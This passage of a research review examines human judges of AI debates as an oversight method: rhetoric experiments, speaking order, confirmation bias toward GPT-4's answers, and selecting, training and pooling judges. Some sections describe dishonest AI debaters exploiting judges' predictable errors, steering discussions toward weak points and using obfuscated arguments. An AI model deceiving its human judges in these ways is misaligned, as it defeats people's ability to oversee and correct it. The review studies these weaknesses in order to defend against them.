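A judge could also accept the answer an AI system gives when it isn't assigned a side. Consultancy rules this out by making the adviser wrong half of the time, but real AI systems are usually right much more often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it.

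Reading both sides gave people no overall advantage, though it did make them more accurate on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. Judged by overall accuracy, a method that leaves judges 70% accurate would be worse than trusting a system that is right 75% of the time. But a judge who accepts the system's answers will be wrong whenever the system is, and will have no way to tell when that happens.

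## What sways judges of AI debates away from the truth?

Persuasive wording that adds no evidence can change the verdicts of people who judge AI debates. People who know which answer an AI system prefers may also grow more confident in that answer, even when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide such weaknesses, because a debater who can steer the discussion may steer it towards the questions that judges get wrong.

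### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one written debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each made three speeches, with instructions to stick to the story's facts. The judges never saw the story. They earned $4.50 for taking part and another $0.50 if they chose the right side.

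In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used rhetoric meant to exploit a known bias. The other four were ordinary debates. The side using the rhetoric was truthful in half of the 64, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right. The side that spoke first won 67% of the verdicts when it used the rhetoric and 50% when its opponent did. The average advantage of using the rhetoric is half of that gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Judging from the published figures, and assuming the groups were about equal in size, judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used the rhetoric and about 43% of the time when the untruthful side did.

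The rhetoric was of four types, including anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too much on the first information they receive.

| Type of rhetoric | Shift towards the side using it (points) | Judges who identified that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | 32% |
| Logical fallacies | 7.1 | 24% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | 28% |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 35% |

None of these shifts was statistically significant on its own, because only about 75 people judged debates of each type. The interval for extra length, for example, runs from −0.8 to 22.3 points, so we can't tell from this experiment which type works best.

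The researchers first tested each altered debate on six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the rhetoric and none changed the other way. In other debates, rhetoric that hasn't been screened this way would probably have an effect smaller than 8.6 points.

The judges also had very little evidence to go on. Even in the ordinary debates, only 37 of 72 were right (51%), about what guessing would achieve. The false answers were hard to reject because the innocent suspect in each debate was the one readers of the original story had most often thought guilty. Judges who can't tell from the evidence who is right are presumably easier to sway in either direction. The same rhetoric might matter less in the debates with verified quotations, where 84–88% of verdicts were right, but nobody has tested this.

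### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order caused these gaps, it affected accuracy more than the rhetoric did.

This is hard to establish because there were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story. The truthful side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier to judge. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% for the stories in which the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% for the others. The AI models used for screening did no better on the first two stories, giving 5 right verdicts out of 12 on them in the ordinary debates and 8 out of 12 on the others. But the stories that are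 hard for AI models may not be the ones that are hard for people.

Experiments with mock juries have also had mixed results on whether it helps to speak first or last. Even before this is settled, developers could hold each debate twice, with the order reversed and a different judge the second time, and distrust any verdict that changes.

The rhetoric seems to have helped only the side that spoke second. The first speaker won 71% of verdicts in ordinary debates, 67% when it used the rhetoric, and 50% when the second speaker used it. The second speaker had the last word, which might explain the difference. However, the baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 72 ordinary verdicts.

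### Did the judges notice?

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased debating, meaning a style of argument that might influence them unfairly. In the altered debates, 55% said yes, compared with 49% in the ordinary ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.17, lower than Bond and DePaulo's average of 0.24 for detecting lies. Only 30% of judges in the altered debates correctly identified which side was using the rhetoric.

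The judges who identified it chose that side less often than other judges did (48% versus 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them. But they answered this question after the verdict, and people who have just decided against a debater may be more willing to call that debater biased.

They were no more accurate, at 52% against 51%. The truthful side used the rhetoric as often as the other side, so a judge who marked a debater down for style would sometimes have rejected the right answer.

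Judges' confidence was no guide to accuracy either. Those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, whereas Carro and colleagues found that highly confident verdicts were more reliable than others. The difference may come from the questions, since confidence can hardly track accuracy on questions where judges as a group do no better than chance.

Of the 56 judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others. In a story about a stolen diamond necklace, for example, heel marks pointed to the culprit, but some judges focused on a colonel whose large pockets could have hidden the necklace. In that story, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than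 the others, and very few judges cited any in the two hardest stories. Judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the debater who used rhetoric 69% of the time, slightly more often than other judges did.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

A judge's opinion of the AI system can also be misleading. Recchia and colleagues ran the study described earlier, on advice from a usually correct system. The 2026 AAAI conference version of their paper begins with an encouraging result. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who talked to an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model could alone. This suggested that people can get good answers from a system without fully trusting it.

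Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a more mundane explanation, that many people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. They were most accurate when they sent none.

An invented example shows how this could produce the 2022 result. Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest, scoring about 70. A model is also right 70% of the time, both overall and on the 60 questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the score is 40 + 42 = 82. The pair outscores both the person and the model without anyone evaluating an argument. If a better model also got those 40 questions right, the person would add nothing.

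This explanation is plausible but incomplete. People also talk longer when a question is hard, which could explain the pattern in the number of messages. The 2022 study also found a similar benefit on questions about long stories, which participants could not have known already. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't cover that result.

Their own experiments used questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so that few people would know the answers. In the first, described earlier, people who talked to a model before answering scored 69%, or 73% if they had also read arguments for both answers. The 69% was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. On average, people's odds in favour of the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right, but they also rose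 by a factor of about 2.2 when it was wrong.

The second experiment gave people a better chance to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. The lists didn't help, as people with them scored 73% and people without them scored 74%. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Ten more people researched the questions without any AI advice and also scored 73%.

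Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A later group could earn $15 for each correct answer, and their confidence in wrong answers also rose.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Some of the increase in confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes one in five of its mistakes. By Bayes' rule, a search that finds no mistake should raise confidence from 75% to 79%, even when the answer is wrong, because the researcher can't tell which answers are wrong. A larger increase would mean overestimating how often the search exposes mistakes.

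Neither experiment involved a debate with several rounds, and the researchers say their results are little evidence of whether such debates work, but they do identify a risk. In an ordinary debate, the judge isn't told which answer the AI system would have given if asked directly, but can often guess. If the question is whether an AI system is safe to trust, the judge knows what the system would say, and its good record on other subjects may incline the judge to believe it before the debate begins.

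### Why average accuracy is not enough

Debate experiments mostly report how often judges reach the right verdict on questions the researchers chose. This rate is a good forecast of accuracy in later debates only if similar questions decide those debates, and the debaters help determine which questions decide a debate.

Suppose a judge errs on 5% of ordinary questions, and a debater defending a false answer could end the debate on any of 20 such questions. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge would get at least one of the 20 wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A debater who can identify that question and bring the discussion to it will win most of these debates, even though the judge is 95% accurate on average. This is close to a worst case, since it ignores the opponent, who would try to steer the discussion elsewhere.

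Trained debaters may learn to exploit judges' errors, because training rewards whatever wins the debate. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which rhetoric to use, so they did not test whether debaters would learn to do this through training.

Judges' errors do more harm when they are predictable. If all judges misread the same 5% of questions, a dishonest debater can win on those questions every time. Debaters cannot plan around errors that fall at random on different questions for each judge, and over many debates those errors favour neither side. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use, treats systematic errors as the real concern and random errors as something that training should average out.

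The sketch proposes trial debates as evidence that systematic errors are rare enough, but lists several difficulties. Judges may do well in mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts, but badly on subjects where they can't. Judges may also have biases that nobody has discovered, and it is unclear how rare the errors would need to be. According to the sketch, getting good human judgements will probably be one of the most challenging parts of the argument.

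### Assuming a limit on human error

Irving's 2025 proposal, mentioned at the start, is to assume that people rarely err and to let the debater who attacks a claim overrule some of their answers. The assumption is:

probability that the human answers x wrongly ≤ ε, when x is drawn from μ

Here x is a question, ε is a small limit such as 5%, and μ is a distribution specifying how likely each question is to come up.

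Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may reject the human's answers to any set of questions making up at most ε of the distribution, so he could correct exactly those the human gets wrong. If both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, only claims with arguments robust to these errors survive.

In practice, Bob could not write out such a long list of questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking the copy, nicknamed Cliff, whether to reject each question as it arises. Developers would also try Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out much of the debate in advance.

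Choosing μ is a harder problem. If μ covers the questions people normally encounter, the 5% that the assumption lets people get wrong could include nearly all the strange questions in trained debates. That choice could also make the rule useless. Suppose there are 100,000 equally common everyday questions, and a dispute about a drug trial depends on 40 of them. Bob may reject 5,000 questions, including all 40, so Alice cannot defend even a true claim about the trial.

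The other option is the set of questions that trained debaters actually put to the judge, which developers can find by running debates. But people may get far more than 5% of these questions wrong, and measuring the error rate requires right answers, which developers often won't have. They could roughly estimate it by comparing the judge's answers with those of expert teams who have much more time. They could also raise ε until debates stop producing useful answers, then lower it a little. That would allow for as many errors as the method can tolerate, though people may make more.

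### Can an opponent point out the fault?

The natural reply to all of this is that a debate has two sides, so if one debater hides a weak case behind jargon, the other can say so. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows for arguments that warn the judge about biases that might mislead them.

The detective-story experiment did not test this reply. When one side used the rhetoric, its opponent's speeches stayed exactly as they were in the ordinary debate, so the opponent never answered the jargon or named the fallacy. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side can respond, but the opponents in their experiment responded only to the underlying case. The results show that an opponent's presence alone doesn't cancel out the rhetoric, though a specific rebuttal might.

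Some faults should be easy to expose, because the judge can see them in the transcript. If a debater claims there are only two possible explanations, the opponent can supply a third, and the judge doesn't have to trust either debater to see the point. There is also some evidence that honest debaters start with an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed, and presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This advantage helps judges reach the truth only when the models' beliefs are true.

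But an accusation of manipulation may not be enough. About half of the judges saw bias in the ordinary debates, so they might believe a false accusation against an honest debater as readily as a true one against a liar. Even a rebuttal that completely removed the effect of the rhetoric would only have returned these judges to the 51% accuracy of the ordinary debates. To do better, they needed help with the evidence, so the honest debater would have helped them more by explaining why the heel marks mattered than by complaining about its opponent's style.

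The honest debater also has to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. UK AISI points to earlier OpenAI experiments with human debaters, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. In the worst case, called an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the argument contains a mistake but neither can find it in a reasonable time. The honest debater can then say only that something is wrong, and a judge has little reason to accept that.

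Ambiguity may be easier to deal with. A debater might use a word in one sense early in an argument and another later, and a judge who sees only the final step would miss the change. The OpenAI researchers proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy doesn't know how the debate has developed since, so it cannot adjust its definition to fit the later argument. People cannot be copied, so the method is difficult to test with human debaters, and Michael and colleagues did not use it.

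## Can better judges be found, trained or combined?

Selecting judges, training them and combining their verdicts can each improve the judging of AI debates a little. People differ in how well they evaluate arguments, but hardly at all in how well they spot lies. Practice at analysing arguments makes people better at evaluating them. A majority vote beats a single verdict only on questions that most judges get right.

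### Superforecasters and superjudges

Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges" in the way that forecasting research had found "superforecasters". In the Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of world events, and each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. As *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recounts, these amateurs beat many professionals, stayed accurate for years, improved with practice and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there a year or two later.

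Luck alone cannot explain the superforecasters' success. According to Tetlock, about 70% of one year's group were still in the top 2% the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected by chance.

Identifying unusually accurate judges would take many test debates. If a developer accepted anyone who judged at least 14 of 20 debates correctly, a person with a true accuracy of 60% would pass about 25% of the time, and a person with a true accuracy of 70% would fail about 39% of the time.

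The test debates also need known answers, whereas developers want judges for questions without them. Irving and Askell would therefore like a filter that doesn't require known answers, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. Khan and colleagues used a filter of this kind when they kept the judges who agreed most with one another, but selecting for agreement can favour a shared mistake as readily as a correct answer. It is also unclear whether someone who judges biology debates well would judge economics debates well. Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over between subjects even though expertise often doesn't.

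### Lie-detection "wizards"

Choosing judges for their ability to spot lies looks unpromising. In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo analysed 247 samples of people judging strangers. After removing the variation in scores that luck would produce, they found that the standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point. If the average judge is right 54% of the time, even someone two standard deviations above average would be right less than 56% of the time. People differed more in how readily they believed others, and the speaker's credibility affected the verdict more than the judge's skill did.

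Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan disagreed. *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, which they wrote with Mark Frank in 1999, reports that two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging whether people on videotape were lying. In 2004 O'Sullivan and Ekman said they had tested thousands of people and found 29 "wizards" of lie detection.

Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the wizards' scores. In an invented example, 10,000 people each judge ten statements, with a 54% chance of being right about each. About 200 of them will get at least nine right. If those 200 take two more such tests, about 34 will get at least eight right on one or both. O'Sullivan answered that Bond and Uysal had ignored one class of experts and misrepresented how she and Ekman had identified the others.

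Testing high scorers again is the best way to settle the matter. Two American correctional officers scored over 80% in a first assessment and 90% in a second. A few such people could exist without changing Bond and DePaulo's averages much. But the officers relied on nonverbal behaviour, so their talent would not help them judge a written debate.

### Who evaluates arguments well?

People differ more in their ability to evaluate arguments, and psychologists can partly predict this ability. One predictor is actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other opinions, take evidence against one's own beliefs seriously and delay a conclusion.

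In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) had 1,325 Finns rate how well justified 70 short arguments were. The arguments were about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power, and 50 of them were fallacies. One fallacy was that cannabis should be legalised because many people who abuse harder drugs would switch to it. The table shows how several traits correlated with ratings of the fallacies. A negative number means that people with more of the trait tended to rate the fallacies as less well justified.

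| Trait | Correlation with ratings of fallacies |
|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | −0.39 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.38 |
| Resisting intuitive but wrong answers | −0.29 |
| Enjoying effortful thought | −0.24 |
| Familiarity with the rules of argument | −0.15 |
| Intellectual humility | −0.10 |
| Trusting one's intuition | 0.27 |

With a correlation of 0.38, open-mindedness is a rough filter for choosing judges. If a developer kept the more open-minded half of a group, about 62% of those people would also be in the better half at rejecting fallacies, compared with 50% of people chosen at random.

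Even this may be too optimistic, because someone who gave every argument a low rating would seem good at rejecting fallacies, and such general scepticism doesn't help a judge choose between two debaters. However, in a smaller sample of 278 Finns, people with a more analytic thinking style were also better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

People's opinions may explain some of the correlation too. Open-minded participants gave lower ratings to fallacies against genetically modified food (−0.38) but not to fallacies in favour of it (0.04), perhaps because they were more likely to approve of it. Attitudes often predicted ratings better than any of the traits did, with correlations of up to 0.61.

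Open-mindedness does not seem to stop people from favouring their own side. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reviews 25 years of research on the trait. Open-mindedness predicted how well people evaluated arguments, even after researchers controlled for cognitive ability, and how well they did on many other reasoning tasks. But it did not predict whether they avoided favouring their own side, which Stanovich and Toplak call a paradox because avoiding this bias is the essence of the trait. An open-minded judge may therefore be a good choice for a debate about an unfamiliar story but as biased as anyone else about a political question.

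Measuring the trait is also difficult because researchers mostly ask people to describe themselves. One item is the claim that people should always revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that secular people imagine giving up a trivial belief, such as which shop has the better deli counter, while religious people think of their faith. Scores on short questionnaires with many such items correlated between −0.5 and −0.7 with measures of religiosity, compared with −0.25 to −0.40 for longer questionnaires. A developer who used a short questionnaire to choose judges could unintentionally exclude religious people.

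There is less evidence about numeracy. Superforecasters scored higher than other forecasters on numeracy tests, and numerate jurors are less easily swayed by how an expert words a probability. Marin and colleagues didn't measure numeracy. Their test of resisting intuitive answers involves some arithmetic, but it has too few items to separate skill with numbers from the habit of checking one's first thought. Numeracy would probably help most in debates that depend on statistics.

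### Teaching people to analyse arguments

Argument mapping is the best-studied way to teach people to analyze arguments. Students draw a diagram with the conclusion at the top, the reasons for it underneath, and lines showing which premises support which claims. Objections go next to the premise they attack. Students thus practice working out how premises support a conclusion, a skill Harrell found untrained students lacked.

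Claudia Álvarez (2007) pooled studies of how much students' scores on critical-thinking tests improved over about one semester:

| What students took | Improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary university courses | 0.12 |
| Critical-thinking courses in philosophy departments, without argument mapping | 0.34 |
| Courses with a lot of argument-mapping practice | 0.78 |

Most of these studies had no randomly assigned control group, so some of the improvement may come from unusually keen students choosing a course in argument mapping, or from people doing better the second time they take a test. A larger meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015), which required comparison groups, found an average effect of 0.30 for teaching critical thinking by any method. Lie-detection training had about the same effect, but it mostly made people more suspicious.

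The skill seems to transfer to unfamiliar arguments. Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) taught argument mapping to first-year students at Princeton and tested them with logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam. The students improved by 0.71 standard deviations compared with a control group, enough for the average trained student to outscore about 76% of untrained ones. Again, the researchers did not assign students to the course at random.

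These exam questions use short, self-contained passages, and no opponent is trying to mislead the reader. It is harder to show that training carries over to practical decisions, but in 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias, either before or after the students worked on a business case in one of their courses. The students did not know that the case was part of the research. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the inferior solution that the case seemed at first to support.

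None of the debate experiments described earlier compared trained judges with untrained ones. Khan and colleagues trained all their judges, so the training may have contributed to the 88% accuracy, but there is no way to tell how much.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than one person. Suppose three judges each have probability p of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p):

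probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 65%, this gives 27.5% + 44.4%, or about 72%. If p is 45%, it gives only about 43%, which is worse than a single judge. Adding judges magnifies the effect in both directions:

| Accuracy of each judge | 3 judges | 7 judges | 25 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 72% | 80% | 94% |
| 45% | 43% | 39% | 31% |

Real judges' errors are correlated, because they read the same debate and share many of the same biases. Suppose every judge always gets half of the questions right, but misleading arguments reduce each judge's chance of being right to 30% on the other half. Each judge's average accuracy is 65%. A majority vote would be right 61% of the time with three judges and only 51% of the time with 25, because on questions where each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

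Voting helps on a question when most judges are right about it, so the judges' average accuracy does not show whether voting will help. If trained debaters steer towards questions that people tend to get wrong, a bigger panel makes this strategy more effective.

### Does discussion add anything?

Discussion could help where voting doesn't, because someone who has noticed a flaw can point it out to the others. This works well on logic puzzles, where people can recognise the right answer once they hear the reason for it.

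Group discussion also seems to help a little with detecting lies. In *Group Discussion Improves Lie Detection* (2015), Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley describe four experiments in which people judged statements either alone or after talking in small groups. The groups were right roughly 60% of the time, several points more often than individuals. They were mainly better at recognising lies, and neither a general increase in suspicion nor majority voting explained the improvement. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges who are each right 54% of the time would reach only 56% by majority vote.

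In a much larger experiment on questions of fact, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five. Averaging the answers of four groups gave a more accurate estimate than averaging thousands of individual answers. This is encouraging, but averaging estimates lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out, which can't happen with wrong verdicts in a debate with two possible answers.

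### When confidence misleads

A panel could also give more weight to the judges who are most confident. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues found in 2010 that two people judging faint images together could outperform the better of the two alone, if they could talk freely and were about equally good at the task. One explanation is that they told each other how sure they were.

The psychologist Asher Koriat tested this explanation in 2012 without letting participants talk to each other. He paired up people who had answered separately and, for each question, took the answer of whichever one was more confident. These answers were usually more accurate than those of the better member of the pair, but they were less accurate on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat concluded that confidence reflects how many other people would give the same answer, not whether the answer is correct. For example,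 whatever leads many people to think Sydney is the capital of Australia may also make them very sure of it.

Weighting votes by confidence therefore has much the same weakness as counting them equally. UK AISI also suggests giving less weight to poorly calibrated people. That would help with people who are always overconfident, but not with a mistake that nearly everyone makes confidently. It would also require a record of each person's past verdicts on questions with known answers.

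### Panels judging AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested these ideas on their debates about unfamiliar technology. To test voting, they took 216 people who had judged debates separately and sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. They then counted each group's votes, either equally or weighted by confidence. Under the weighted rule, one judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two judges with a confidence of 40 each.

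| Groups | Majority vote, before → after debate | Confidence-weighted vote, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |
| 36 in which most members had a true general belief | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| 36 in which most members had a false general belief | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |

Both methods gained 19.4 points, the largest improvements in the study, but the debates themselves account for much of that. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Voting exaggerates this improvement because it magnifies errors before the debate and right answers after it. After a debate, panels were right 62.5% of the time and individuals 59%, which is the more useful comparison. The 3.5-point difference could easily be chance, although the panels' accuracy is close to the 63% that Condorcet's formula predicts.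 The advantage of weighting by confidence amounts to two groups out of 72.

The last row of the table shows, however, that when most of a panel started with a false belief about the topic, the majority was still wrong after the debate more often than it was right.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people judged a debate alone and then discussed it by text chat for 3 to 10 minutes, mostly in groups of two to four. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Only 13 people changed their answers, six to the right one and seven to the wrong one. In another experiment, 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a rise that could be due to chance. Average confidence rose by about 5 points in both experiments.

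One likely reason is that the members of a group had all read the same debate and were told not to look anything up. If none of them knew whether Concorde had existed, they could not find out by talking. The mock jurors in the experiment by Salerno and colleagues did become better at telling a sound expert from an unsound one after discussing the case, but they had a lawyer's explanation of the flaws to discuss.

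Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 made a bigger difference, raising accuracy from 61% to the 74% mentioned earlier. When Carro and colleagues raised the cut-off to 85, accuracy rose only to 75%, and 27.6% of the verdicts were left. A developer who needs an answer to a particular question can't discard nearly three quarters of the verdicts, but one who is training an AI system can train it on those that remain. Training this way would also reward debaters for making judges feel certain, and in the detective-story debates the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

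Carro and colleagues varied the diversity of their AI panels, but not of their human ones. They had instructed the AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the seven judges were a mixture of models with different invented backgrounds, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the uniform panels (16.5% against 8.6%), but less often in the mixed panels (11.1% against 27.8%).

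Copies of a model are far more alike than any group of people, so the effect may be smaller in human panels. But the effect suggests that selecting judges could reduce the benefit of combining them. Choosing people who score well on the same questionnaire, or who agree with one another, could produce a panel whose members are individually better judges but make the same mistakes.
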